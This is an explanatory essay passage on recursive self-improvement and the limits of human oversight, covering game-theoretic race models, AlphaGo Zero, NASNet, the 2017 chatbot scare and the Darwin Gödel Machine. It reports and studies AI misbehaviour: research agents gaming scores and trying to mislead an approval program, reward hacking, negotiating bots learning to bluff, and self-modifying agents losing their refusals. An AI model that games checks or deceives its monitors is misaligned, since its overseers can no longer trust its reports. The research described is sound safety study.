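A fault can be repaired only if someone notices it. Suppose a company's reviewers can read everything its AI researchers produce, and that output then doubles every four months while the number of reviewers stays the same. After a year, the reviewers can read only an eighth of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, add that people under pressure to review large amounts of work quickly will probably catch fewer mistakes.

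A large volume of results is manageable on its own, because reviewers can take samples. If 1% of results contain a fault, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty result, whether the total is ten thousand or ten million. But sampling is poor protection against a single disastrous fault, and it is useless if the reviewer cannot recognise a fault.

Difficulty is therefore the more serious problem. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, observe that human feedback may no longer be informative enough to improve a model once the model approaches human ability in a field. They see this mainly as a reason to automate evaluation, and they look forward to systems in which people only start the process. That would keep improvement going but remove the human check.

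A person might also remain in the process but have no real influence on it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares this to a judge deciding on bail after opaque software has labelled the defendant high-risk. Judges may already be reluctant to overrule the software, and he expects it to be even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues that its successor is safe. In the most extreme case he considers, AI systems understand the world through concepts that people lack, and asking people for guidance would be like asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey.

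Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer can verify each step of a suitably written proof, and running a program shows whether it passes its tests. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call such tasks crisp, and call tasks without clear standards of success fuzzy. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Research on making AI more capable has plenty of measurable targets, but alignment research has to rely on indirect evidence, because nobody can safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. If this is right, human review will fall behind soonest in the work meant to keep AI under control.

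### Rivals who press ahead

A developer worried about any of this could slow down until its methods of control caught up, but it might then lose its lead to a less careful rival. People often call this situation a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if both had held back. In October 2026, some participants at a meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, rejected that description. The game theorist Conitzer, who attended, built a small model to see who was right.

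Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it, but each project does expected damage d to both players. (Conitzer writes r for the damage, but r is used above for the returns to research.) If the damage from two projects adds up, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player starts** | 1 − 2d | 1 − d |
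| **Player holds back** | −d | 0 |

Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − d whatever the rival does, so a self-interested player starts if d is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2d, which is worse than if neither had started when d is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only if d is between 1/2 and 1. At d = 3/4, both start and each loses 1/2. At d = 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2, so there is no dilemma. At d = 3/2, starting leaves a player worse off, so neither should start even if the other has.

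The last case changes if a second project adds no danger, perhaps because recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A player who holds back while the rival starts then suffers all of the damage and gets none of the benefit. At d = 3/2, each player gets 0 if both hold back, −1/2 if both start, and −3/2 if only that player holds back. Each player does best by doing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it.

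Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two assumptions. The table below includes a middle case, in which two projects do 1.5 times as much damage as one.

| Damage from one project | Two projects do twice the damage | One and a half times the damage | No extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1/4 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| d = 3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and gain |
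| d = 3/2 | Neither starts | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking its promise, so an agreement between rivals needs enforcement. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to keep its promise as long as it is confident that the other will, so inspections that provide this confidence may be enough. Conitzer gives the example of two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other might as well light some too, but it would be strange for both to end up doing so unless they had got used to candles when candles were small and safe. He suspects that AI companies have formed a similar habit.

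The claim that competition makes a race unavoidable is therefore too strong. If the danger is as great as many people at that meeting believed, each player does better by holding back as long as the other does too. However, the model assumes that both players agree on d. A company that puts d at 1/4 will start whatever a more worried rival does, and the rival may then follow. Since nobody can measure d, disagreement about the danger may contribute more to a race than the structure of the game does.

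### AI that does alignment research

A popular proposal for keeping AI under control without slowing its development is to have AI do alignment research as well. If that research speeds up along with the rest of AI research, the gap between what AI can do and what people can control need not widen.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model using about half an hour of computing time, and received a score based on three to five tests. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions,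 and the rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

The researchers kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. The leading method improved the model's score on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also gave 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. In a fairer comparison, some agents started from a human idea and others chose their own direction,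 and the two groups did about equally well.

The experiment closest to recursive self-improvement used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. That is striking for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising directly for the audit score, whereas the work on small models had used the audit as a separate test.

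The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in most of these the agent reran an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. In eight cases the agent tried to mislead the program that approved its proposals. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so the count would miss any kind of cheating that the model tends to overlook.

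Bowkis and colleagues worry about this sort of shared blind spot. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people gather evidence that the next generation is safe, and argue that the evidence could be convincing but wrong even if no agent sabotages it. Training rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the mistakes that survive are the ones judges miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. They already cut corners on hard work, too. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

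Combining sound studies can also lead to a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least one in twenty. Human researchers share assumptions too, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they believed that light travelled through an invisible ether. Later experiments corrected the physicists, but researchers might discover a mistake about a very capable AI system only after someone had deployed it.

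Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much worse these problems are for AI researchers than for human ones, but they propose experiments that would help to find out. Their argument is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, who chose failures that people already knew how to measure and cite Bowkis and colleagues on the limits of that choice. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Their success therefore depended on people having built several good tests for each failure. For a failure that nobody has yet seen, the agents would have no such tests to work towards.

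Chen and colleagues also expect some serious failures to appear only when a system works for days at a time. Testing a remedy would then take days instead of half an hour, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability even if AI did the research on both. Conitzer thinks help from AI is worth having but calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. Creating the automated researcher would be the last piece of alignment work people did, and he doubts they could do it well without a clearer idea of what they were guarding against.

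## Three projects of 2017: AlphaGo Zero, NASNet and Facebook's chatbots

When Chollet and Yudkowsky argued at the end of 2017, a few systems already used AI to do part of the work of improving AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero produced its own training material by playing Go against itself. At Google, one neural network designed much of another, called NASNet. Newspapers were alarmed instead by two Facebook chatbots that negotiated over books, hats and balls.

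### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and improved by playing against itself, a method called self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in the journal Nature, describes a program with two parts, a neural network and a search.

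The network takes in the board and the recent moves. It produces a probability for every possible next move and a forecast of the result, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search is ordinary software that looks ahead. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest value of

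$$Q + P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}.$$

Here Q is the average forecast for the positions that the search has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of tries for all moves from that position. (The real formula also multiplies the second term by a constant.)

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. After 16 simulations, the search has tried A 11 times with an average forecast of 0.1, and B three times with an average of 0.3. A's value is 0.1 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.3 and B's is 0.3 + 0.1 × 4/4 = 0.4, so the search tries B next, although the network gave A a higher probability. If B's average stays high, B gets most of the remaining simulations and the program will probably play it.

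Training then makes the network more like the search. It adjusts the network's numbers to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a s_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty that keeps those numbers from growing too large. The first term shrinks as the forecast v approaches the actual result z. The second shrinks as the network's probability for each move, $p_a$, approaches the share of simulations that the search gave it, $s_a$. The next games use the adjusted network, which guides the search better, so the network has better moves to learn from.

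The method works because the search plays much better than the network alone. Silver and colleagues measured both on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The fully trained network scored 3,055 when it picked its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with the search.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, the second time with a network twice as deep.

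| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent | AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| Match score | 100–0 | 89–11 |

The first run overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught version was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of play and came to prefer some that were new to human players. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners are taught.

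### Why the loop stayed within the game

As AlphaGo Zero's network improved, so did its search, which produced the network's training data. Part of the training process therefore improved along with the program. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program becomes "its own teacher" and improves by a small amount in each round.

But training could change only the numbers in the network. People had supplied the rules of Go, which the search used to work out where each move would lead and who had won. The definition of a win stayed the same however well the program played. People had also chosen the size of the network, the number of simulations, the training schedule and the rule for adopting a new version, which had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far. AlphaGo Zero could not change any of this, and being good at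 Go would not have helped it write a better learning method.

There was one small exception. Before the 40-day run, an automatic procedure used the network from the three-day run to tune a few numerical settings of the search, so one system's network helped to adjust its successor. But the researchers had set up the procedure themselves, and it adjusted only those settings.

The ratings also suggest that progress slowed. The first run took 36 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739. The second run, with a larger network, finished about 1,450 points above that rating after 40 days. The comparison is rough because the networks and thinking times differed, but the slowdown resembles the levelling-off that Yampolskiy expected of software that improves within a fixed method.

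In December 2017, DeepMind extended the approach to other games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The program, AlphaZero, used one design for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. AlphaZero played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero, without using the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated.

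This did answer the complaint that such programs were good for only one game. Still, DeepMind's researchers had written the general method, and somebody had to give it the rules of each new game. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with "structured problems" such as protein folding, but AI research rarely has that kind of structure.

### NASNet, a network designed by another network

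NASNet came closer to Good's idea of a machine that designs machines. Designing a neural network for images means choosing which operations it applies to a picture and how to connect them, which usually took experts a lot of work. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) used a small network, which they called the controller, to do part of this work.

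The controller generated a design, and software built a network from it and trained that network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. The controller's score was the network's accuracy on 5,000 pictures held back from training. Training the controller on these scores made it more likely to repeat the choices behind high-scoring designs. To save computing power, the researchers had the controller design only two small building blocks, called cells. They then stacked copies of the cells, in a layout they chose themselves, to make a larger network for ImageNet, a much bigger and harder collection of photographs.

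The search used 500 graphics processors (GPUs) for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. Zoph and colleagues give the total as 2,000 "GPU-hours", evidently a mistake, and a table in *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a different search method, lists it as 1,800 GPU-days. An earlier version of the method used 800 GPUs for 28 days.

The largest NASNet labelled 82.7% of ImageNet test pictures correctly with its first guess. That was 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation. An unpublished human design had also reached 82.7%, but with much more computation. A small version of NASNet for mobile phones beat human designs of similar size by 3.1 points.

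The controller relied heavily on human work, so its success doesn't show that an AI had become a better AI designer than people. For each pair of cells it made 50 choices from short menus, including a list of 13 operations that researchers already used widely. Those menus allow about 5 × 10³⁶ combinations, many of them equivalent, but the controller could not propose an operation that was missing from the list. When Zoph and colleagues picked designs at random from the same menus, the best result was only a little over one percentage point worse on CIFAR-10. They took this partly as a sign that they had built the menus well. They also found a new training technique, unrelated to the controller, that significantly improved the final networks.

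The process also ended after one step, because NASNet could label photographs but could not design a successor. The controller learned to make better proposals during the search, but its own design stayed the same, so this was not recursive self-improvement.

### The chatbots that drifted from English

Facebook's chatbots were meant to negotiate with people, not to design AI (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017, *Deal or No Deal?*). Two agents saw the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and had to agree on how to divide them. Each agent had its own secret values for the items, which added up to 10 points. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

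The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a model to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had the model negotiate against another copy of itself and adjusted its parameters to favour whatever earned more points. They also added a planning step, in which the model considered ten possible replies, simulated several ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the reply with the highest expected score.

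When the researchers updated both agents during practice, the pair drifted away from human language. The agents earned points only for the deal they reached, so a garbled message earned as many points as a proper sentence if it led to the same deal. Because both agents were changing, one could also adapt to the other's odd usage. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Much of the output looked like nonsense, such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me", with the last two words repeated several more times.

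Lewis and colleagues dealt with this by freezing one agent, so that the other always practised against a partner that still imitated people. They also retrained the learning agent on human conversations after every four updates based on points. The agents in their main results negotiated in English, and few of the people who bargained with them seemed to notice they were talking to a machine.

Practice made the agents much better at beating the frozen partner, but it did far less for their results with people.

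| Agent | Average score against the frozen partner | Average score against people | Share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues concluded that training for points worked better than imitation in negotiations with people. This is true of the deals the agents closed, where the version with both additions averaged 8.0 points and the imitation model 6.2. But people often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept repeating its demands. If failed negotiations count as zero, the most heavily trained agent did no better against people than the imitation model. Self-play suited AlphaGo Zero because a copy of the program obeyed the same rules as any other opponent, whereas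 the frozen chatbot was a poor substitute for a person who could get annoyed and walk away.

The paper also contains a finding that deserved more attention than the garbled English. Some agents showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, then "conceded" it in exchange for something valuable. Nobody had programmed this tactic; the agents learned it because it earned points, which makes it a small, early example of misalignment.

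### How the story became a panic

The first reports were calm. On 14 June 2017, the day Facebook announced the research, the news agency AFP published *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), which mentioned the bluffing as a curiosity. The Atlantic wrote about the strange language the following week, and Poetry Foundation's *'balls have zero to me to me...'* (2017) shared it with poetry readers.

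BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, later traced how the story changed. On 14 July the design magazine Co.Design asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they cannot understand. It correctly reported that Facebook had chosen to require plain English. Over the next eleven days, Elon Musk called AI an existential risk and quarrelled publicly over this with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. On 29 July the website Inquisitr combined the dialogue from Co.Design's article with the plot of the Terminator films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and many Indian outlets ran the agency's version.

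By then, the press was reporting a change to an experiment as an emergency. BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI* claimed that the company had to act because humans could not decipher the new language. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", as The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported with some scorn. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* placed the shutdown days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg. That timing was impossible, because Lewis and colleagues had described the drift and their remedy in a paper published in June.

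Lewis told Snopes, a fact-checking site, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He said the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots misused English and had changed the training to get the behaviour it wanted. He added that if that counted as shutting down AI, every researcher did so whenever they stopped a job on a computer. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

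The reports were partly true, since the researchers did halt some runs, but the motive they gave was made up. Facebook wanted bots that could talk to its users, and a private code was no use for that. Other researchers were trying to get agents to invent languages, and Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel of OpenAI had published such an experiment in March.

Corrections came quickly, but the story persisted. British newspapers ran alarming articles on 1 August, and the BBC had debunked them by the next day, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). Four years later the false version was still spreading on social media, and Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) corrected it again. Batra was reminded of it in early 2026, when some AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, posted about wanting private channels.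 He told Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, that people want to see intention in behaviour that has an ordinary mechanical explanation.

### More alarm, less self-improvement

The alarm had little to do with how far a system could improve itself. AlphaGo Zero improved over many rounds, with each gain helping to produce the next, but only in Go. NASNet was a single step in which AI helped to design AI. Zoph and colleagues published it in July 2017, the same month as the chatbot scare. The chatbots only adjusted to a practice partner. They could not alter their own training, and the researchers corrected them without resistance.

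One likely reason is that the chatbots' failure was easy to quote. Anyone could read the garbled sentences and wonder what they meant, while a table of ImageNet scores was unlikely to alarm most readers. The word "shutdown" also implied that the machines had been about to do something dangerous.

Although the story was false, there was a reasonable concern behind it. People who monitor agents by reading their messages will miss a great deal if the agents stop using ordinary language. Kahn, who dismisses the 2017 panic, thinks it quite likely that agents trained mainly by trial and error would develop codes that people struggle to follow if the agents had to cooperate. When Snopes asked Lewis whether such languages were dangerous, he said no, because AI systems always pursue the goals that people give them. But the agents in his own paper learned to bluff while pursuing exactly the goal they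 had been given, which is a reason to doubt that pursuing the given goal is enough to make AI systems safe.

Facebook had a practical reason to keep its chatbots' language readable, because it was building them to talk to people. A company whose agents deal only with one another would have less reason to train them to use plain English, unless it wanted to check what they were doing.

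## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, which AlphaGo Zero and NASNet could not do. He called it a Gödel machine, after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. The machine searches for proofs alongside its ordinary work, and it changes itself only once it has proved that

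$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{change now}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep searching}],$$

where U is a measure of success that the designers supply and 𝔼 stands for its expected value. "Keep searching" includes the chance of finding a better change later, so the machine would not accept a small gain that ruled out a larger one.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that works in practice. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show that no general method can decide whether a change improves a program, so some good changes would never be proved good. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool for running tests, which might seem certain to help a programming agent but can confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup. Proving that the tool helps would require proving how a neural network with billions of parameters will respond to tasks nobody has seen yet. A Gödel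 machine would probably keep searching for such a proof and never change. Even a valid proof would show only that a change raises U, so it would not help if the designers had chosen U badly.

Language models made it possible to take a cruder approach, trying a change and measuring the result. The Self-Taught Optimizer, an early example that Zelikman and colleagues built in 2023, is a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of other programs and keeps the ones that score highest. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes its distinctive step, which is that the program also works on its own source code.

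### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies trial and error to agents that write software. Each agent consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The system rewrites the code but does not change the model. It starts with an archive of one simple agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The system then runs for 80 rounds.

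Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where α is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents already made from it. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and has four working offspring, while a newer one solves 40% and has none. Their weights are 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10 and 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the weaker agent is nearly three times as likely to be the next parent.

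Next, a second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, worded like a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The new agent then takes a test of ten programming tasks and, if it does well enough, a longer one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine stores each new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half the agents in the main experiment met this condition. Keeping weaker agents is useful because a change that does harm at first can make a later improvement possible. Two ancestors of the best agent in that experiment scored below their own parents.

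The changes were the kind a competent engineer might make. The agents could now view part of a file and replace a single passage without overwriting the rest. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one.

### Scores, controls and cost

Zhang, Hu and colleagues evaluated the system on two benchmarks: SWE-bench, a set of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system, each with one feature removed.

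| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the original agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. An unchanging programmer could therefore produce roughly 60% of the improvement without recursive self-improvement. The rest may have come from improved agents making better edits, but the evidence for that is thinner. The Polyglot scores in the table are based on 50 tasks, so the ten-point gap is a difference of five tasks. The researchers report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. Both versions ran for the same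 number of rounds, but their budgets differed. A full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 when the original agent made every edit.

Picking the highest scorer out of many agents on a small test tends to overstate how good that agent is. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 38.0% on the small test, while the starting agent scored 14.2%. Answers could also have leaked into the agents, since o1 could see the hidden tests for the tasks it diagnosed, but the researchers inspected the code and found no sign of this. Better evidence comes from the agent developed on SWE-bench, which scored 28.9% on Polyglot even though no Polyglot tasks were used in its development.

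Results with other language models were mixed. Running the improved SWE-bench code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised that model's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the improved Polyglot code, which the system had developed for OpenAI's o3-mini, added only about one point with either of two Claude models. Simply replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a larger gain than 80 rounds of self-modification produced.

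The system could not change the model, the instructions given to o1, the rules for choosing parents and storing agents, or the benchmarks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think such a system could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this out because of the cost. In a separate experiment they found reward hacking, in which an agent got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

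### Agents that edit the improvement procedure

The fixed instructions to o1 specified what sort of improvements to look for. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with an improver, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The change matters most outside programming. Getting better at programming will probably make an agent better at editing its own code too, but getting better at writing poetry may not.

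The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether conferences had accepted scientific papers, and on writing the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, accuracy on the papers had risen from 0% to 71%, and the robot score from 0.06 to 0.37. The first agent scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and some of the early gain came from fixing that. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks by hand reached 59% and 0.35, which were not statistically significant differences from the hyperagents' results. The improver had therefore adapted the procedure to new kinds of work roughly as well as human engineers had.

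It did so partly by adding features to its own code that tracked scores from round to round and stored notes for later rounds. In a note from one run, it wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many of them, while version 64 was better balanced, and it recommended combining the two.

Other recent systems change different parts of the procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators change in stages along with the agents. This could keep the tests challenging as the agents improve, but it also makes progress harder to judge. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that a higher score may then reflect a change in what the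 test measures.

All these systems depend on a capable model. For the security study *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), Roesner and Kohno tried to run Hyperagents with several open models. Even the largest, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also had to fix an accidental leak of answers in the Hyperagents setup, which is a reason to replicate the Hyperagents results independently.

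### Freezing the improver

A rising score alone cannot show that a system has become better at improving agents, because an unchanging improver can also keep finding better task agents, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiments. A fairer test compares the improver from the start of a run with the one from the end, allowing neither to change further and giving both the same agent to improve in the same number of attempts. Any difference in the results must then come from the improvers.

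Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had already been run on tasks involving papers and robots and tested them on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They allowed 50 attempts. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over five runs.

| Improver | Task agent at the start | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | From the earlier run | 10 points |
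| From the earlier run | Original | 62 points |
| From the earlier run | From the earlier run | 63 points |

The practised improver was clearly better than the original, and its advantage carried over to a new subject. This result is the best evidence described here that a system has improved its own ability to improve. In a similar test, the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of zero.

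The gain is less impressive than it looks. The task agents again started from zero because of formatting errors, so much of the practised improver's lead may have come from being able to fix such errors. Another experiment started with a competent grader designed by people, and 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

The advantage also faded with time. When the improvers could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier practice reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The practised improvers had already reached 63% in 50 rounds while frozen, so another 150 rounds and the freedom to rewrite themselves added about one point. Practice gave them a head start, but there was little sign that the gains built on one another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not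 establish self-accelerating improvement.

Recursion also requires an improved improver to be better at producing the next improver. Luo and colleagues propose a two-round test for this. In a simple version, the original and improved improvers would each rewrite a copy of the original improver's code. Researchers would then freeze the two results and compare how well each improves agents on new tasks. If the improved improver had produced the better one, that would show recursion. Pu and colleagues add that both improvers need equal budgets, with the resources used in earlier rounds counted separately. Even then, progress might not accelerate, because the gains could still shrink from one round to the next, as they do when r is below 1.

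### Whether safety survives self-modification

A change that raises a score can damage behaviour that the score does not measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such damage in agents that learn from their own work.

One experiment used a programming agent built on a large Chinese model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through three rounds of SWE-bench tasks and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these notes. In another experiment, software spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, followed to solve ordinary programming problems. The researchers asked for harmful code before and after these changes. They also tried a simple remedy in each experiment, telling the first agent to treat its notes as reference material and not as rules, and the second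 to consider safety when choosing between answers.

| | Before | After | After, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Rearranged steps: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Rearranged steps: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

None of the rearranged steps looked dangerous. The software now made three attempts and combined them into a final answer. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step favoured detailed answers, which is sensible for ordinary programming but makes the response to a harmful request more harmful. The process had not rewarded the agent for refusing such requests, so nothing prevented it from becoming less likely to refuse as it improved.

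Changing the model's weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks the models generated themselves, and every one became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in the two models they followed over 200 training steps. Later safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

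Memory could instead cause a sudden change. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its behaviour had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The earlier calculation about successors assumed a constant chance of failure at each step, which would describe this agent poorly.

These experiments show that the damage can be large, but not how common it is in working systems. The test of the agent's notes compared the agent with and without them, so it cannot separate the effect of what the agent had learned from the effect of filling its instructions with programming advice. Shao and colleagues also found that agents often created insecure tools and reused them, with unsafe results in 65.5% of cases on average. This shows a weakness, but not that the agents became less safe,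 because there was no comparison from before they began making tools.

Later work has tested whether faults pass from one version to the next. Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in a benchmark, and the improver in Hyperagents then added a bad security habit to the task agent's standing instructions. Later versions inherited the habit and wrote insecure code for harmless, unrelated tasks. According to Pu and colleagues, this continued even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Because the tampering was deliberate, the experiment doesn't measure how often such faults arise by accident. It does show that further improvement won't necessarily remove a fault that doesn't affect scores.

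*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes research in which even accurate memories about a user weakened an agent's safety by making a harmful request look legitimate. The survey also warns that a benchmark can miss a gradual decline even if it records every change, because the standard for accepting changes may also have shifted.

### What small experiments say about frontier models

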